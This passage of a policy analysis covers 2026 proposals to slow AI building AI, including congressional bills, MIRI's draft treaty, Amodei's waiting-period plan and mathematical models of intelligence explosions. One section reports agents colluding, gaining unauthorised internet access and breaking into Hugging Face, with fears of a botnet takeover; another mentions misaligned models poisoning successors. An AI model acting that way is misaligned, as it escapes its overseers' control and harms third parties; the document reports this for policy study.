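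Calero disagrees with Sanders and Casar about pausing. He argues that a pause that comes too early stops progress while researchers still know little about the dangers, and that developers may catch up once it ends. He would rather let capabilities rise slowly through the period when preparation is most useful. But he allows that a full pause could be right in some conditions, for example if harm would come very abruptly or without warning. Many supporters of the Sanders bill believe those conditions already hold. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of current development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

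### MIRI's draft agreement

National caps leave foreign developers free to continue. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that accepted the same limits. Khanna consulted MIRI, among other groups, about his bill.

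The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the House bill. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model, since a developer could otherwise keep improving an old model indefinitely. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. People could keep using existing AI applications. The draft also restricts some kinds of research.

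To verify compliance under MIRI's proposal, members would keep track of AI chips, and any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s at full speed, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training. Somebody who hid a cluster just below the chip limit could therefore train a banned model only very slowly, and a faster project would have to hide many more chips.

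On-site inspections would partly answer Koonin's complaint that outsiders can't tell what a cluster is running. Inspectors would still have to find the chips that companies had already sold around the world, and each government would have to let foreign inspectors near some of its most valuable technology. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and they warn that progress in AI could make the agreement's limits less effective.

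### Definitions, thresholds and government power

Critics of hard limits often start with the wording, since "self-improving" could mean either full or partial RSI. Khanna's summary partly addresses this by targeting models that change their own objectives or controls independently. But a company could get around a ban on independent changes by having a person approve each one. Casar focuses on what a system is capable of, which closes that loophole but also covers models that nobody uses in the forbidden way.

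A limit on computing power avoids much of this problem because it applies equally whether people or AI systems do the research, so the regulator doesn't have to decide who "led" an experiment. The regulator must still decide what counts as research, which is nearly as difficult for Calero's cap. A limit on single training runs is easier to define than either, but it doesn't restrict most R&D compute.

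Fixed thresholds also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take only about 10²⁴ in two years, and the pause in the House bill would no longer cover it. The secretary could lower the threshold each year, but would then have to supervise smaller companies and perhaps universities. Calero points out that the problem grows with time, because breaking a limit becomes cheaper, so more people can afford to do it, and they also gain more from it.

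MIRI leaves a larger margin by starting with a lower limit, and it restricts research partly to stop these efficiency gains. Calero's cap on R&D compute is also meant to slow them. The objection is therefore much more damaging to a fixed limit on training runs alone than to a limit that also covers research. Even then, a cap limits computing power, which is only loosely connected to the capability people fear.

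Calero reports the argument that a government given such powers would use them even where another tool was better. An agency that licenses every frontier model could also favour companies close to the president or threaten those that criticised him. Under the House bill, a member of the president's cabinet would set the threshold each year, and the penalties for violations would include prison sentences and corporate dissolution.

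Legislators could reduce officials' discretion. Calero suggests "circuit-breakers" that tighten the limits automatically when a measure, such as the share of a company's computing power that goes to internal research, passes a set level. He also suggests a schedule that applies unless officials override it. He proposes these mainly because central decision-making is slow, but they would also give officials fewer chances to favour some companies over others. The drawback is that the rule hardest to abuse, a fixed number in a statute, goes out of date.

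WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a narrower power in the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development only if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power would be harder to abuse than general licensing. But the secretary would have to recognise the danger in time, and people who expect sudden harm doubt that anyone could.

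### Prospects after the November elections

Congress has passed none of these measures. In early November, The Standard reported that both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill were still in committee, the Senate version in the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee and the House version in the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

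The newly elected Congress will probably be more sympathetic to hard limits. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona and an early sponsor of the House bill, wants her party to make a pause and a ban on superintelligence its top priority from the first day. Controlling the committees would at least let Democrats hold hearings and bring a bill to a vote.

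Passing it would be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Landes doubts that Democrats would unite behind 20-year prison terms. Some groups that worry about superintelligence also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Voters approved about 33 local restrictions on data centres in November, but Landes attributes those votes mainly to concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so they are weak evidence of support for limits on AI research.

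President Trump is the largest obstacle. He has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and in September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". His Executive Order 14409 rules out the central mechanism in both bills, mandatory licensing of new models before release. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A Democratic majority would need many Republican votes to reach that threshold.

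Republicans have supported milder or more conditional bills. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act with the Democrat Ted Lieu. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Another Republican, Pat Harrigan, is co-leading the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides says would help the government track how far AI is building the next generation of AI. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to hurry pending bills on AI oversight.

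Binding rules on monitoring, or an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, seem possible in the next two years, especially if Congress attaches them to a bill Trump wants to sign. A federal ban or general pause seems very unlikely while he is president, unless an accident changes his mind or the minds of many Republicans. His term ends in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

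## The case for mild measures

Mild measures may be all that Congress can pass while Trump is president, but their supporters think they would still be worth having. A measure is milder when its cost or delay is smaller relative to the value of the next step to the developer. A two-month wait before a developer may use a new model in research is fairly mild, since training the model can take longer.

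A delay of that kind gives people time to study each model before it helps to build another. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that misaligned AI systems could "poison" the development of their successors. If a company discovers a fault only after the model has spent two months writing training code, it has to check everything the model worked on.

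Mild measures also do fairly little harm if the danger turns out to be overstated. A company that has to wait can still do research with its previous model, so it loses only the extra speed the new one would have added. To run even a weak rule, a government has to decide which models the rule covers, collect records and find people who can check them, all of which it would also need to do for a stricter rule.

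### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had come to favour slower progress. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers. Current models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

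Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests, but they contacted one another, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into the company. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

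He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But he does not want training to stop, because he thinks delay does harm too. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to bring many more cures.

His September plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common limits among companies in democracies, and whatever coordination with authoritarian governments proves possible. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to agree on standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

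### The 60-to-90-day wait

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period before anyone could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. The period would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the passage in his reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

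Amodei wanted a principled line between partial and full RSI. A waiting period provides one without requiring anyone to measure how much of the research AI "leads". An inspector would only need to check which model the company used, when, and for what purpose.

The last of these questions could still cause trouble. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei would probably allow narrow exceptions for work on alignment, security and safety. Those exceptions would raise Dean Ball's problem of how to tell safety research from capability research.

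The rule would not by itself stop a company from selling the new model, or from training the next one with help from older models. It might also not cover small updates, so a developer could make a series of minor improvements, none large enough to trigger it.

An earlier proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), addresses that gap by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. The wait would start when the developer gave an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters. Until it ended, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. This is stricter than Amodei's rule, which covers only capability research. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already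 causing damage.

The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered forbidding this too, but expected that companies would then submit fewer versions for testing. Better algorithms would also pile up unused and speed up progress later.

### Anthropic's own rule

Anthropic's 14-day rule has nearly the same structure as the law that Amodei proposes, but is much weaker.

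| | Proposed law | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days after training |
| Models covered | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Each model that advances the frontier |
| Use barred | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at making future models more capable |
| Likely exemptions | Alignment, security and safety work | Safety and security work |
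| Who can change it | A qualified agency could lengthen it | Anthropic |

According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation. A company can reasonably accept a weaker law than it wants, because if it waits alone, its competitors gain time on it, whereas a law would hold them all back. Anthropic could also drop its own rule whenever it became inconvenient. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

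Some of Anthropic's other steps show what people might do with extra time. Besides delaying its next training run, the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell from that number how serious the issues were, and the company could have fixed many of them without delaying anything.

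### The other four principles

Amodei's first principle is that companies should assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Most attention now goes to released models. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, but could limit sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.

His second principle is mandatory testing, by government agencies or organisations they license, for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Testers would also check the company's security by trying to steal its model parameters and algorithmic secrets. The third principle is that every frontier developer should admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.

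Amodei combines these mild duties with stronger powers. Under the second principle, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Under the fifth, which he calls pacing the frontier, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each one. It could then block any model that crossed a threshold without those measures, even if the model posed no imminent danger. This would go further than the emergency power in the Frontier Act. Hot Air reports that Amodei would give the job to the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that he prefers this approach to limits on computing power.

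Amodei's full plan is a short delay backed by something close to a licensing system. The licensing part depends much more on testing than the delay does. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, according to Common Dreams (2026). If they are right, an agency could easily approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one. A waiting period does not depend on that judgment, because it applies to every model above the threshold whether or not anyone has found a problem. It may accomplish little if the tests are poor, but it does not certify the model as safe.

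Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with both points.

### What evaluators and disclosure could change

Anthropic already publishes risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Embedded evaluators could look at what the company left out. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and check whether staff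 follow the safety practices the company claims to have.

A waiting period would be hard to enforce without access to the company's logs. The logs would probably show whether engineers had used a new model on its third day to debug a capability experiment, which nobody could tell from outside.

Dean Ball opposes broad limits on RSI, but in February he argued for independent checks in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He objected that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe their safety practices but assign nobody to verify that they follow them. He compared this to a law that made Walmart report its income but let no auditor check the figure. Private firms could do the auditing under public oversight, as they do in finance, where he roughly estimates that fees average less than 0.1 percent of a company's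 revenue.

Ball did not want the government to set safety standards at that time, because he thought officials would probably make existing practice worse. Yet he supports audits, which suggests that disclosure and verification may be the easiest part of Amodei's plan to pass.

Mowshowitz supports them too, but doubts that they will have "teeth". He thinks a company such as xAI or Meta could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework written for SB 53 and a separate one of its own. He also says that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report are consistent with that explanation. A statute could settle what evaluators may see and whom they may tell, but somebody would still have to act on their findings.

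### Preparing a brake before using it

A government could also prepare to slow AI down without yet doing so. Employees of frontier companies called for this in their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and asked for the effort to be international. On the day the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, tried to make the idea more specific. A government would first identify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would then encourage companies to move staff and computing power out of that research. Some of these resources would go to spreading useful AI through the economy, and some to making further automation safer, for example by fixing vulnerable software or developing better ways to control models.

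Thresholds might help people with very different expectations to agree. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do most AI research gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. Fist and Khan also worry that if nobody prepares, frightened politicians might pass something much cruder after a serious accident. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent new chips from being used for anything else useful.

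Fist and Khan set out seven goals and promised 23 specific policies to achieve them. The government would require transparency about automated research, build up its own expertise, and plan how to manage the risks while speeding up defensive and commercial uses. It would support technology for verifying what developers are doing, invest in society's resilience to AI, keep open the option of international cooperation, and extend America's lead. The last goal could conflict with managing the risks. If American companies extend their lead by automating research faster, they bring forward the danger that Fist and Khan want time to manage. Export controls on chips would avoid this conflict, since they extend the lead by slowing America's rivals.

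Chan, Winter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their September paper. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both known for warning about AI. They argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They want governments to get a clearer view of automated research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects.

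Their most detailed proposals concern what companies should report. Some of these, such as incident reports, match the recommendations in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, governments would also need to know how companies divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. To notice one starting, they would need to know what share of research contributions AI makes and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

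A government with these figures could tie its rules to them. For example, it might automatically double a waiting period once algorithms began improving twice as fast as before.

### Starting weak and tightening later

Much of the case for mild measures depends on their leading to stricter ones. A 60-day wait is easier to pass than a ban, and companies and officials would learn where the loopholes are by running it. annawang suggests starting with 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or during long tasks. Lifland wants much longer waits but values Anthropic's 14 days partly as practice.

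Under Amodei's plan, the agency could lengthen the wait without a new vote in Congress, which would help if AI were improving quickly. But it might still act too late. If companies came within a year of full RSI, an agency that began with a 60-day wait might have time to lengthen it only once or twice, and it would be doing so just when the new models were most valuable and developers had most reason to resist.

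Others fear that officials would tighten the rule too readily, or for bad reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An agency that could extend a waiting period indefinitely could turn it into a ban.

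The worry applies more to the power to block particular models than to the waiting period. The wait treats every developer alike, so a president could not easily use it against one company he disliked. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but would still rather the government made them than the companies. Congress could also cap the length of the wait and require a vote to extend it. That would protect companies from an overbearing agency but make the agency slower to respond in an emergency.

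### Critics who find it too weak

Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, compared that development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h. Once he saw the 14-day rule, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, also called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

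These critics' best evidence is Amodei's own target. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the wait would add only about four months. That estimate comes from one model of how AI research might accelerate, and other assumptions would change it. Still, Amodei has not explained how a wait of 60 to 90 days would produce the year or two he wants. He may be relying on the agency to lengthen the wait, or on the power to block models.

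Lifland supports the wait but thinks making superintelligent AI safe will require many years of slower development. No American lead is that long, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, a pause would delay AI's benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would still oppose a pause if every relevant country joined it, since the answer would show how much of his objection is about China.

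Much of this dispute is about how hard alignment is. If a few months' study of each model is usually enough to find and fix its faults, mild measures could make a large difference. If researchers need a decade to discover methods that work on systems far more capable than people, a few extra months will not be enough, though they might leave more time to agree on stronger measures. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

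A weak law could also make a stronger one less likely. Westover and Sheffield fear that if models were judged case by case, developers would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". A plain waiting period gives no such approval, but politicians might still pass one and consider the matter settled.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Amodei proposed these rules less than two weeks after his company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Hot Air, a conservative blog, accuses him of using safety concerns to get the government to slow his competitors, and argues that many of the auditors he has in mind have close ties to Anthropic. Critics had questioned the company's motives before the proposal. When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think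 it was "a genuine call to slow down". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) noted that it would be convenient for a company earning billions if its competitors stopped developing new models.

A waiting period would not obviously favour Anthropic. The company with the best new model would lose most by having to leave it idle, so the rule would hurt Anthropic when it was ahead and help it when it was behind. Anthropic has strong competition from Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. As for the auditors, METR made Anthropic's redactions public, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. Amodei would also allow evaluators to come directly from the government.

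Whether incumbents would shut out smaller companies, as critics charge, depends on where the law sets its threshold. Amodei says that the regulation Anthropic supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. But Hot Air reports that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. The laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. If the report is accurate, a much smaller company could face duties that Anthropic can meet more easily. Congress could avoid this by tying the threshold to the best current models, much as Amodei's waiting period does.

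Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essay. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state AI laws. It would also have kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now wants states to be free to go further and the government to be able to act before harm is imminent. He has promised to make passing such laws one of his top priorities, but Bullock expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong legislation. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

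## What a small cost or delay does to a self-reinforcing process

A tax that makes research 10 percent slower and a rule that adds two months to each new model have very different effects on a process that speeds itself up, though they can look equally mild.

### Ten doublings

Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, on some agreed measure, and takes k times as long to build. If k is 1, every generation takes the same time, and capability grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If k is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With k at 1.2 and a first generation of 180 days, the tenth generation takes about two and a half years, and all ten together take almost 13 years.

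If k is below 1, each generation is shorter than the last, and their total length stays finite no matter how many there are. With k at 0.7, the first generation takes 180 days, the second 126, the third 88 and the tenth only about 7. The sum approaches 180 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 600 days, but never passes it, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never passes 1. Mathematically, capability doubles infinitely many times before day 600. No real process could do that, but one might follow the curve for a while before it reached some limit.

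In this example, ten generations take about 583 days and multiply capability by 1,024. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured k. The table compares a percentage slowdown with a fixed wait added to every generation.

| Policy | Time for ten generations | Generations finished by day 584 | Limit on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 583 days | 10 | None |
| Every generation 10% slower | 641 days | 6 | None |
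| 14 days added to each | 723 days | 5 | One doubling per 14 days |
| 60 days added to each | 1,183 days | 3 | One doubling per 60 days |

The 10 percent slowdown lengthens every generation but leaves k at 0.7, so the infinite series of doublings takes 660 days instead of 600. The difference on a particular day can still be large. When the unhindered process has multiplied capability by 1,024, the slowed one has multiplied it by only 64, though it reaches 1,024 58 days later.

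The 60-day wait makes the first generation only a third longer, but it lengthens the tenth from 7 days to 67. No generation can take less than 60 days, however short the rest of the work becomes, so an unlimited number of doublings can no longer fit into a finite time. One doubling every 60 days would still multiply capability almost 70-fold in a year. Even a 14-day wait, the length Anthropic has adopted, delays the tenth generation more than the 10 percent slowdown does.

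### Larger jumps and smaller fixes

The result depends on each generation only doubling capability. Suppose instead that the first generation doubles it, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. Capability then reaches 1,024 times its starting level after four generations, and the 60-day waits add 240 days instead of 600. A company that faces the same wait for small and large improvements has a reason to save up its ideas and make fewer, larger jumps. That could defeat part of the wait's purpose, because people learn about the dangers of stronger models partly by studying weaker ones.

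A company might also improve its AI without a new model, by giving an existing model better tools or rewriting the software that organises the model's work. If these gains were large enough, they would continue throughout the wait. The arithmetic also assumes that the whole wait adds to the cycle. A company that uses an older model to prepare the next training run during those 60 days loses less than 60 days.

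These assumptions probably matter more than the exact length of the wait. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by 126 days, which is about what two full waits would add. Ten full waits would add 600 days.

### Ord on generation time

The philosopher Toby Ord proves a more general result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many models of RSI assume that capability rises continuously, at a rate that depends on its current level raised to some power. If the power is above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord objects that feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up a speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the room. In AI development, each step may take months or years.

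Ord shows that once a model includes these steps, a singularity requires both that capability grow without limit and that generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity, even if every generation improves on the last by an astronomical factor. The sum is finite if the times shrink by a constant fraction. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of this in which the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the second took one, and a singularity came after four years in total.

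Any lower limit on generation time therefore rules out a singularity, and a legally required wait would set such a limit if companies could not work around it. Ord expects a limit to exist anyway, because every way of improving AI seems to need some minimum time. He thinks capability will probably grow exponentially at the speed of human research at first, then accelerate as AI shortens the generations. Once generations can get no shorter, growth would settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off. A waiting period would slow that faster exponential growth.

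But it would not guarantee a manageable pace. With a fixed generation time, capability can still outgrow any exponential if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord also points out that a steady speed-up can be dangerous even without further acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

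Companies might be able to get round a wait with smaller fixes, because some of the feedback loops Ord discusses are much faster than others. A loop that runs through new chip-making equipment may take decades, one that runs through better pretraining (the main training run) takes months, and a model may be able to redesign the software around itself in seconds. Ord thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. If he is right, a rule about new models would slow the loop that matters most, but otherwise a company could make a lot of progress within 60 days.

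### What makes the generations shorter

The example assumed a value for k. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask what would determine that value. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues' basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find new improvements, often making it harder because people tend to find the easy ideas first. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along the second loop to get its strength, then add the strength of the first. If the total is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no people or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

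Suppose that making algorithms 1 percent more efficient directly raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.4 percent. It also makes AI 1 percent more capable, which raises the rate by another 0.5 percent. The total is 0.9 percent, so improvements keep coming but the growth rate gradually falls. If AI became more useful in research, so that the 0.5 percent rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.2 percent and growth would accelerate.

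If the elasticities stay constant, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the last, where E is the total. This factor is the k of the earlier example. A total of 0.9 gives a k of about 1.07, and a total of 1.2 gives about 0.87. The k of 0.7 in the table would require a total of about 1.5.

But the elasticities may well change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, which could cause growth spurts that end by themselves. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a company's chips is 50 percent efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. After that, progress depends on the parts of research where AI helps less.

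They also try to work out whether the condition holds now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that AI progress can accelerate on its own only if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. A rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent. By these figures, AI is speeding up research, but the process would not yet accelerate without more people or chips. They add that the gain per point seems to have been rising.

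The gap between 9 and 15 percent is weak evidence either way. The 9 percent figure is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process, which range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold. They found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research. Their basic model also leaves out revenue. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, so a company's progress could accelerate even if the software loop alone were too weak to cause it.

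### A reproduction number for AI

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold by a different method. He defines a number, R, that works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. A disease spreads only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. In Burtsev's model, a small improvement in AI makes later research more productive, which produces further improvements. This effect grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

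To calculate R, Burtsev starts with how much a better model could help research in ideal conditions. He multiplies this by the share of that help that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Overall research effort is not in the formula, so in his simplest model a company that doubles its spending moves faster but doesn't change whether improvements reinforce themselves. A measure that cuts all research effort by 10 percent slows progress but doesn't change this either. For the same reason, the percentage slowdown in the table did not change k.

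The length of the development cycle isn't in the formula for R either, but it limits how fast an improvement's effect can grow. However much a company spends, the effect can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. If a cycle takes six months, a waiting period that adds 60 days cuts this maximum rate by about a quarter but doesn't end the amplification.

Burtsev illustrates the possible outcomes with simulations that all use a six-month cycle and differ only in how much AI could help research. He chose the starting assumptions so that, without help from AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2050.

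| Scenario | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 24 | 96 |
| R always below 1 | 21 | 74 |
| R slightly above 1 for a time | 13 | 25 |
| R well above 1 for a time | 8 | 11 |
| Strongest feedback | 4.5 | 5 |

These are not forecasts, and he places AGI and superintelligence at arbitrary points. But they show that the threshold matters less than it sounds. Feedback too weak to reinforce itself still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Even with the strongest feedback, R eventually falls below 1 because progress gets harder as the system approaches the limits of its methods, but by then the system has passed both milestones.

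Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose two similar companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's published ideas and tools. Their combined R is 1.1, but a regulator that checked each company separately would find only 0.7.

### When a small cost changes the outcome

A small cost can turn an accelerating process into a slowing one only if the process is already close to the border between the two. A 5 percent cut is enough if R is 1.05, but an R of 2 would have to be halved. Mandatory human review could lower R if reviewers rejected AI's contributions or couldn't keep up with them, so that fewer reached the next model. If reviewers approved everything after a delay, the review would have the same effect as a waiting period.

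A policy could also slow each generation more than the last. To raise k from 0.7 to 1 this way, a government would have to make the second generation take 43 percent longer than it otherwise would, the third about twice as long, and the tenth nearly 25 times as long, which is far from mild. If k were 0.97, adding about 3 percent more delay with each generation would be enough, and the tenth would take only about 32 percent longer.

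Nobody could be sure that a process was near the border. Ord argues that measurements over a short period can't show whether growth will keep accelerating, because that depends on what happens at levels of capability nobody has reached. Measures of AI capability are also noisy, and small differences near the border can greatly change the long-run outcome. A government might therefore impose a cost just large enough to push the process across the border, or just too small, and not find out which until much later.

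Most mild measures are best judged by how much they delay the process. A flat percentage slowdown lengthens it by a roughly fixed percentage. A fixed wait adds the same delay to each generation that has to observe it, so its relative effect grows as the generations get shorter. How much a particular tax would slow the process is a separate question, since companies can respond to it in several ways.

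### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement of this loop inside a company comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They examined whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. According to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic gave them data on its training methods, training compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts for future ones. They also interviewed staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers have given it access to models.

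METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express reported that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

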